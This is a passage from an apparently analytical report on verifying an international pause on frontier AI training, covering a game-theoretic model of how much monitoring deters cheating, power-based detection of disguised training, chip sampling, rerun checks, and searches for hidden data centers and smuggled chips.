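| both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| it waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

In the model, monitoring produces findings, each of which is public proof that a country is cheating. If a country cheats, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance that none arrives within the response window of w months is e^(−mw). Gan sets w at 12 when the pause begins. If a finding arrives within the window, the other country restarts its own program and both get the race payoff of 1.0. This assumes that restarting is a credible response. If no finding arrives in time, the cheater gets 3.2.

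A country complies if cheating is worth no more than cooperation:

e^(−12m) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−12m)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives e^(−12m) × 2.2 ≤ 1.5, so the monitoring rate must satisfy

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / 12 ≈ 0.032 findings a month

At this rate, a breakout has a 32 percent chance of being detected within 12 months, and detection takes about 31 months on average. Such weak monitoring can deter cheating because a country that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it fails (1.0 instead of 2.5). The required chance of detection is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 32 percent, which is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the penalty, as in the monthly lottery.

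The required rate of findings depends on the response window, w, as well as the payoffs. It is inversely proportional to w, so a country with six months to respond instead of twelve needs twice as many findings a month.

### The most the parties would pay

Monitoring is expensive, and each country can refuse the agreement. Gan charges each of them 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than the race, of which 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Neither country will spend more than this gain on monitoring, so

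m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 findings a month

An agreement is possible at any detection rate from 0.032 to 0.056 per month. The highest of these rates gives a 49 percent chance of detecting cheating within 12 months. No rate works if the window for detection is shorter than about 6.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the agreement is worth.

Both countries prefer the bottom of the range, because once monitoring deters cheating, extra monitoring only costs money. But if a country cheated anyway, its breakout would have a 68 percent chance of success at the minimum rate. Gan calculates the rate needed to keep this chance down to a chosen level β as ln(1/β)/w. For β = 5 percent, that is 0.25 findings a month.

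| Findings a month | Chance of detection in 12 months | Chance that a breakout succeeds | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 (just deters) | 32% | 68% | 0.9 |
| 0.056 (the most they would pay) | 49% | 51% | 1.5 |
| 0.19 | 90% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% | 6.7 |

The 95 percent rate is about four and a half times what the countries would pay for. They would accept it only if monitoring cost 6 per unit instead of 27. On Gan's numbers, two rational governments could therefore sign an agreement that deters both from cheating but would probably fail to catch either in time if it cheated.

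### How much rests on the chosen numbers

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra. The two bounds are short enough to check by hand, so the inputs are a bigger worry than the algebra. Gan acknowledges that the values he assigns to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he calls the other national values illustrative.

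Small changes in these inputs can make the agreement impossible. If a government valued an unanswered breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, perhaps because it thought its own project fairly safe, the chance of detection in the window would have to be 50 percent, slightly more than the parties would pay for. Unequal rivals are also harder to deter. In Gan's example, the leader would win 60 percent of the control in an open race, so the weaker country gains less from cooperating. The required chance of detection therefore rises from 32 to 43 percent, while the most that country will pay for falls to 0.051 findings a month.

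The cost of 27 per unit has no real-world counterpart either. Kokotajlo's guess for Plan A's first round of monitoring hardware was single-digit billions of dollars. Two governments that feared a catastrophe would surely pay that, so the participation limit might be far above 0.056. But Gan counts only resources, and a government may care more about the secrets inspectors would see.

Other assumptions make deterrence look easier than it would be. In the model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, catastrophes happen only at the end of the game, and nobody discounts the future. Gan notes that dropping either of the last two assumptions would raise the monitoring needed, since a cheater caught late would then lose less.

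This analysis also assumes that each country is a single rational actor that compares expected payoffs. Real governments contain ministries, armed services and companies that may not share the national calculation. The head of a secret project might expect a promotion if it works and blame the politicians if it starts a race, so inspections that deter the president may not deter the project head.

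Monitoring above the minimum only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that pauses while its rival races gets 1.0 if a finding comes in time, the same as if it had raced too, and 0.6 if none does.

### When deterrence is enough

The 68 percent chance of success applies only if somebody attempts a breakout. If deterrence works perfectly, nobody does, and inspections better than the minimum make no difference. The chance that an agreement fails is the chance of an attempt times the chance that it succeeds. With a 10 percent chance of an attempt, the chance of a successful breakout is 6.8 percent under minimum monitoring and 0.5 percent under monitoring at the 95 percent level. Minimum monitoring would match that 0.5 percent only if the chance of an attempt were below 1 percent.

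Whether 6.8 percent is tolerable depends on the harm to the victim, which is small in Gan's numbers. A country that waits while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, compared with 1.0 in a race. With those payoffs and minimum monitoring, a country that intends to comply would rather sign than race if it thinks the chance of its rival attempting a breakout is below 36 percent.

For a country that expects to be at the mercy of whoever builds superintelligence, the victim's payoff might be −20 instead of 0.6. Neither of Gan's bounds contains that payoff, so the minimum deterrent rate is still 0.032. But the country would now sign only if it put the chance of an attempt below 4 percent. If monitoring caught 95 percent of breakouts in time at the same price, the country could sign with a rival it trusted much less, accepting up to a 25 percent chance of an attempt.

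Deterrence is a reasonable standard for violations that the other side could survive and answer later, such as a register submitted late or a single run slightly over MIRI's threshold. A breakout to superintelligence requires a high probability of timely detection, and Gan's minimum is far too low for that. A government could reasonably disagree if it were confident that its rival feared the race equally, because breakout attempts would then be very rare.

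Inspectors can reach the 95 percent level more easily if they have several independent sources of information, because the rates of findings add up. A source that produces 0.05 findings a month would miss a breakout more than half the time over a year, but five such sources together produce 0.25 a month, which is enough to reach 95 percent. This works only if the sources can fail separately. Cameras, meters and inspectors at registered buildings would all miss chips that a cheater puts in an unregistered one.

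## Can inspectors tell what declared data centers are doing?

A data center that declares 10,000 H100s and says they only answer users' questions has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At the training speed assumed in MIRI's thresholds, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 280,000 chip-hours, just under 4 percent of that total. To rule out such a run, inspectors have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time that month, or 99.7 percent of their time over a year if the operator spreads the run out that long. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a violation would take all 10,000 chips nearly four months, so inspectors could use much cruder checks.

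In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of evidence that inspectors could combine: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. But the paper is about rules on runs that use thousands of chips for months, and MIRI's limit applies to far smaller runs.

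### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors can start without new technology by walking through the halls, counting the chips, comparing them with the register and putting up cameras. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart say countries could start doing this immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection "currently deployable", although it takes a lot of labor. A count shows that the declared chips are in the building that day, and cameras show whether anyone removes them later, but neither shows what the chips compute.

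Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay in each reply would show the farthest it could be from that server. But the chip would have to identify itself with a secret key stored on it, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think location reporting probably needs better chip security.

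An operator could also leave the chips in place and tamper with them or with the monitoring devices attached to them. Seals and cameras make this harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that monitored chips could log when they are switched off, so the operator has to explain the gaps. But Baker and colleagues say engineers still have to develop tamper-proof server enclosures, so inspectors would also need to pick some chips at random and examine them closely.

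Suppose each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. One altered chip then escapes with probability 0.999, and n altered chips all escape with probability 0.999ⁿ. The chance that inspectors pick at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Aarne and Petrie work this out for a batch of 1,000 newly made chips and get 63 percent. (Their footnote calls it the chance that inspectors pick none, which is a slip.)

| Altered chips | Chance of picking at least one when testing 1 in 1,000 | Share to test for a 95% chance |
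|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 330 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 1 in 1,700 |

The top row matters most under a strict treaty, because 100 altered H100s could finish a forbidden run in about four months. Inspectors would need to examine about 300 of the 10,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the examination destroys the chips, the sample would cost about $9 million, at $30,000 per chip. Examining a new sample of 1 in 1,000 chips every month would be cheaper and would give a 70 percent chance after a year.

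These figures all assume that inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. If inspectors recognized only half of the altered chips they examined, the 63 percent in the table would fall to 39 percent.

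### Recognizing training by its power use

When a model answers a question, the chip passes data forward through the model. During training, the chip also works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, then updates the parameters. The update mostly moves data, so the chip's power use dips briefly.

The operator's own power readings prove little, since the operator could use software to invent them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

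They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the software on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. It recognized training at least 99 percent of the time under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current while an H200 did its declared work, then had software flag any departure from that pattern. The software therefore needed no examples of training. On a test day, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds.

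This method depends on a reference recording that includes all the declared work and nothing else. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so they soon notice the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat later training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can check the monitor by running known training on the chip, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the silent failures.

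Kimpson's monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many monitors together, but both experiments used a single chip, so neither tested this. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, and he did not test an operator who adjusts its disguise to the detector.

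A meter on the building's power supply would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. With a meter that takes two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five minutes, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

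The most effective of eight disguises hid training from the power-monitoring method in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs using that disguise. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed nearly twice as much compute, or more, to reach the same result. But all the power data were simulated. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it.

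Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying work by its power use would be difficult when a state was trying to hide that work. The 2026 results are more encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that the methods work in a real data center whose operator is trying to defeat them.

### Estimating how much the chips did

Power readings might also show how much computing took place, since every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would miss.

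For example, suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each of which could honestly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. Any reading up to 150 fits the declaration. If the declared operations actually used 1 unit each, 50 units are left over, and at half a unit per hidden operation they would pay for 100 more. In general,

hidden operations ≤ (energy left over from declared work + energy left over from overhead) / energy per hidden operation

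Overhead includes cooling and idle power. Hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free, so the true limit on hidden work is the smaller of the two.

Using measurements from A100s, an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work could equal 1.16 times the machine's full capacity if every unknown took its worst value. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A real operator might not achieve this worst case, but a schedule the researchers tested still hid at least 0.41 times full capacity. With only a power meter, inspectors could therefore account for far less than 96 percent of the chips' time.

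With extra restrictions, including that inspectors can rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit on hidden computing falls sharply, to 5.9 percent of capacity. For the example data center, that would still leave up to 425,000 chip-hours a month, one and a half times what a forbidden run needs. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a forbidden run would take over five years on that hidden capacity. These estimates assume that the A100 figure also holds for H100s and that the declared work really ran, which a meter can't confirm.

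### Following the data

Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than is needed to send answers to users. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text, but not enough data for the groups to train a model together efficiently. They think this would need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But a single group of 128 H100s could still complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so the method suits a high cap on training compute much better than one as low as MIRI's.

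Inspectors could also track all data entering or leaving the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway that does this with hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data. It doesn't reveal the data, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The gateway sends hashes of all traffic to the inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure site for checking.

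The sampling formula applies here too. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

Neither country has to trust a processor that the other built. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The gateway also changes the timing and headers of messages, because these could otherwise carry a hidden signal.

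The gateway makes it hard to get a secretly trained model or its results out of the building, though it doesn't stop an operator from training one. It works only if guards and cameras ensure that no data leaves by another route. The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

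Taps on the connections between chips would provide more direct evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions of these taps would require new hardware around the chips.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

In 2021 Jia and colleagues published proof-of-learning, a method that records the stages of a training run so that someone else can repeat selected steps. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* built on it to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The operator saves snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data used between them, and gives inspectors hashes of these files. The inspectors choose an interval, repeat the training from its first snapshot, and check whether they get the next one. Inference is simpler to check, since they only have to rerun a question and compare the answers.

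Two honest runs rarely give exactly the same numbers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that differences in drivers and other software can change the result, so a mismatched hash doesn't prove cheating. Inspectors therefore have to accept approximate matches, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that attacks can exploit a generous margin, especially when the rerun covers a long interval. Its method compares gradients (the parameter changes calculated during training) and allows for the drift between honest runs on different machines.

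*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who pay another company to train or run a model. The system divides the work into small blocks, records what passes between them, and reruns selected blocks in protected hardware. A state would have far more resources than such a company to defeat it.

Reruns can expose false records but can't reveal work that the operator never recorded. To check for unrecorded work, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which inspectors subtract the chip-hours they have verified from the data center's total. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the data center passes. In the example, if inspectors could confirm 6.8 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours, the other 400,000 would still be enough for a forbidden run.

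Inspectors also need to know how long the declared work should have taken, because an operator could overstate the time and hide training in the excess. Baker and colleagues list estimating this time as an unsolved research problem, along with detecting code or data designed to mislead inspectors when the work is rerun.

A large remainder doesn't prove that the operator cheated, because crashed jobs and poor records could also produce one.

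### Checking without learning secrets

To rerun a company's work, inspectors need its model, data and code. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data center for this purpose. The company sends its encrypted data there, and the inspectors send their tests. The computers use hashes to confirm that the company's data is the same data it recorded earlier, run the tests and release only the verdict. Neither side sees what the other sent.

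Some leading AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing that could help. The chip runs only a program that both parties have approved, keeps their data encrypted from outsiders, and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current hardware security technologies would withstand a hostile state. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

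Even a correct verdict could leak information if it were too detailed, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting it to a pass or a fail. The inspectors can keep their test questions secret so that the operator can't prepare for them, and the approved program prevents those questions from extracting the model's parameters.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the neutral site. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true, for example that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing anything else. But Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a "hollow" model can pass such a test with little computation, so a valid proof doesn't establish that the declared work kept the chips busy.

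The sensors could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's design and parameters. Their probe took 10 million readings a second. A building meter that takes two readings a second would presumably reveal much less, but it would also give inspectors less useful information.

To prevent spying, Baker and colleagues recommend simple sensors with open designs that both sides have checked. The operator could take apart a random sample of them and restrict what the rest transmit.

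### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers can train a model across many sites and that algorithms may improve quickly. They think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one type of add-on device would take less than two years to design and test, and would then need to be installed. They also estimate that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research.

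Several months seems optimistic for a device that has to withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around both built-in and external devices until research has made substantial progress.

Whistleblower programs and interviews could start much sooner. Secret training would need engineers, and any of them might talk. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the training and how loyal they are, and Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement could rely on these methods alone.

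A whistleblower's report would still be valuable as an independent source, because an engineer can reveal a secret project without relying on monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, but network taps and power sensors would both depend on trusted sites to analyze the data and on good physical security at the data center. A failure of either the sites or the security could weaken both layers at once.

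### Hardware that reports and hardware that blocks

Monitoring hardware could also enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie compare two ways to use tamper-resistant processors. Reporting hardware lets a country prove what its chips have run, and the other countries decide what to do if it refuses to provide proof or if the proof shows a violation. Blocking hardware prevents chips from running forbidden work, and its rules change only if all the major parties, or a large share of them, sign the update.

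Blocking prevents any government from suddenly abandoning the agreement, because no government can rewrite the rules on its own chips. It also lets every party keep some say over how the technology develops, and it might let inspectors track each chip less closely.

Suppose country A secretly finds a flaw that lets it unlock its chips. Under a reporting agreement, country B can abandon the agreement too as soon as it finds out. Under a blocking agreement, B's chips still obey the old rules until B finds its own way to unlock them, and A can refuse to sign any change. Meanwhile A's lead grows, which raises its chance of winning and so its incentive to cheat. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable.

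Aarne and Petrie say the opposite would be true if a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours. B would still be free to respond, but too late, so it would be better for chips to block the work in the first place. They don't think such a quick advantage is currently plausible.

Blocking is also harder to engineer, because the chip would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips block clearly forbidden training and report on the rest.

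Governments may also dislike giving a rival the power to switch off their computers. Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which chips need regular licenses to keep running. Each country would issue the licenses for its own chips, and its rival could see every license but not block any.

A government could also claim to have lost chips while secretly using them elsewhere. If chips need renewable licenses to run, the parties could stop renewing the licenses of the missing chips. Aarne and Petrie think this could restore confidence after a genuine loss. Licensing would not help with chips built without the hardware for it.

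## Can hidden chips and data centers be found?

Power meters and reruns can only help inspectors check chips in buildings they know about. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents, and researchers using public sources had matched only about 15 percent of that to particular buildings. Governments should do much better because they have customs records, satellites and spies. For a treaty to work, they would still have to find nearly all the chips, because a country that wanted to cheat would use the ones it hadn't declared.

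### Three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a compute treaty into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the existing chips that nobody declared. If the parties track all new chips, the hidden stock cannot grow, so the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, when the treaty starts.

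Researchers Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argue that the search for hidden data centers will be the first verification task to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. If other tasks fail, the parties can still cut power to monitored data centers or halt production at the few plants that make AI chips, but they can't shut down a data center they haven't found. As the threshold falls, inspectors also have to look for smaller buildings, which resemble more of the buildings around them. Secret chip factories might eventually become possible, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to spot than the data centers they would supply.

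They probably underestimate how hard it is to verify what monitored chips are used for. Under MIRI's cap, inspectors at a site with 10,000 H100s would have to account for more than 96 percent of the chips' time. Shutting the site down would work, but it would also stop all its legal work. Since a shutdown is still possible, the order in which they expect the tasks to fail seems right.

Their analysis also leaves out how the United States would check that China was tracking the output of Chinese plants. That output is small so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. But even 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if untracked, would be an enormous gap in a treaty that regulates clusters as small as 17 chips.

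### How much is accounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten take their totals from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips and attributed 15.7 million of them to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

The paper's figure is almost certainly in H100-equivalents, although the paper labels it as chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. The number of physical chips is lower because one of Nvidia's newer chips does the work of two or more H100s. The total is growing fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a count of just over 15 million in January, and the 20 million covers only chips sold up to the end of 2025.

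Epoch AI estimates each company's share of those 15.7 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia's earnings reports, analysts' figures and the companies' capital spending. Nobody tracked the chips from the factory to their owners. The estimates are good enough to rank the owners but too rough to reveal missing chips. The estimate for Google's own TPU chips, for example, ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, which is wide enough to hide a very large secret project.

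Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. The 15 percent of chips with a known location, about 3 million H100-equivalents, comes from a separate Epoch AI project that confirmed sites with building permits, company documents and satellite images. The project looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound depends on every known owner declaring everything it has. If a government and its companies cheated together, they could also hide some of the 15.7 million already attributed to known owners.

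### Sales and production records

Under a treaty, inspectors could replace these estimates with manufacturers' records and compare each customer's purchases with the chips they count in its data centers. Bloomberg's investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates such a comparison. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

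A gap like this gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips went or whether anyone broke a rule. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chips can be installed weeks or months after delivery, so some missing chips are still in boxes. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates allow for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

### Satellites and power use

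Satellites can search a country without its permission. Data centers have to get rid of heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten say cooling equipment distinguishes data centers from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It could fit into 2,000 square meters, and a row of cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

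The table also shows how long a site of each size would take to complete two forbidden training runs, at the training speed assumed in MIRI's thresholds. MIRI would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
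|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

If the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP, a single site too small for satellites to recognize would need years to exceed it, so inspectors would mainly have to worry about many such sites working together. Under MIRI's lower cap, one such site could complete a forbidden run in days.

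The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But nobody was trying to hide the four sites that the classifier missed. If a state did try to hide a data center, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they say the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

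The limit is also measured in power, and chips are getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computation per watt of about 1.6 times a year. After three years at that rate, the same 10 megawatts could run enough of the latest chips to equal about 40,000 H100s.

Inspectors can also search electricity records, because a data center's demand stays high and flat around the clock, while most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which they consider likely too low. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power on this scale, and the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors could plausibly visit every unexplained 10-megawatt customer in a country, but at 0.1 megawatts they would be choosing among millions of ordinary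 businesses. Even if only 0.1% of a million such customers had a suspiciously steady load, inspectors would have a thousand leads, nearly all innocent.

Utilities hold the records, and a government hiding a data center would be unlikely to hand over accurate ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest also monitoring off-grid power generation. They warn that methods for finding underground construction may not be able to tell a data center from a tunnel or bunker.

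Some possible sites, such as the seabed, need different sensors. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers thermal, acoustic and visual surveillance of underwater data centers, which nobody had seriously investigated before, according to the paper. It is unclear whether anyone could build these data centers on the scale that frontier training requires.

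### People who know

Whistleblowers and interviews can expose hidden sites as well as declared ones. Scher and Thiergart also list spies and accidental leaks, and think countries could have all these methods ready in less than a year. A source inside a secret project can also reveal its purpose, which a satellite image of a cooling tower can't show.

But small projects employ fewer people, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and leave fewer documents. A small site also uses less power and has less equipment on its roof, so the different sources of evidence weaken together and are less independent than they look.

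### Chips that got past export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so it has already tried to track where new chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

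Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first began with the chips that indictments and press investigations say smugglers diverted from legal sales, a total of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court, and two cases account for almost 90 percent of the total. To allow for smuggling that nobody noticed, Epoch guessed that 25 percent had come to light, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, partly because investigators detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. After discounts for doubtful allegations, this gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

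The other calculation started with the sellers. In 2024, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores in China that claimed to sell the banned chips, and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, added an allowance for purchases that bypassed them, and got 700,000.

Other researchers have reached broadly similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method in its sales-based calculation.

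Trade records provide a more independent check. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy only a few hundred H100s. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although errors in customs data could presumably explain part of it.

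When a treaty began, Beijing could order the owners of smuggled chips to declare them. The chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, since selling them is legal in China. But if Beijing declared 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that could be all of them or less than a fifth, based on Epoch AI's range. American officials couldn't tell which from the smuggling estimates. As many as 1.3 million H100-equivalents could remain undeclared, enough to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in nine days.

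A treaty could make hidden chips easier to find than they are under export controls, because both governments would have promised to help with the search. But inspectors would lack a clue that reporters used to find black-market sellers, who have to advertise. A state that kept back chips for its own secret project would have no customers to advertise to. Epoch AI notes that schemes arranged entirely by the end user are harder to see.

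### The covert project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much a determined state could hide. *Introducing Plan A* reports the main result, that 1.5 percent of existing chips would stay hidden.

In the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the underlying estimate, which is that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China runs a competent diversion effort, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States enforces Plan A's policies competently. The range is an 80 percent interval, so there is a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The 1.5 percent left over in *Introducing Plan A* is therefore close to the pessimistic end.

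In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025. The interval therefore represents 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million, which, according to a reply, does not yet account for detection. The scenario's own covert project is smaller, with about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the total.

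A project of that size would be a disaster by MIRI's standards, because it could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks. The AI Futures Project is less worried because it compares the secret project with its legal rivals. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, which gives the legal projects 200 times as much compute as the secret one. The AI Futures Project thinks compute drives most progress, so it expects the secret project to fall far behind. It also wants legal progress to come mainly from more compute rather than better algorithms, because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. A full halt would remove this protection because the secret project would have no faster rivals.

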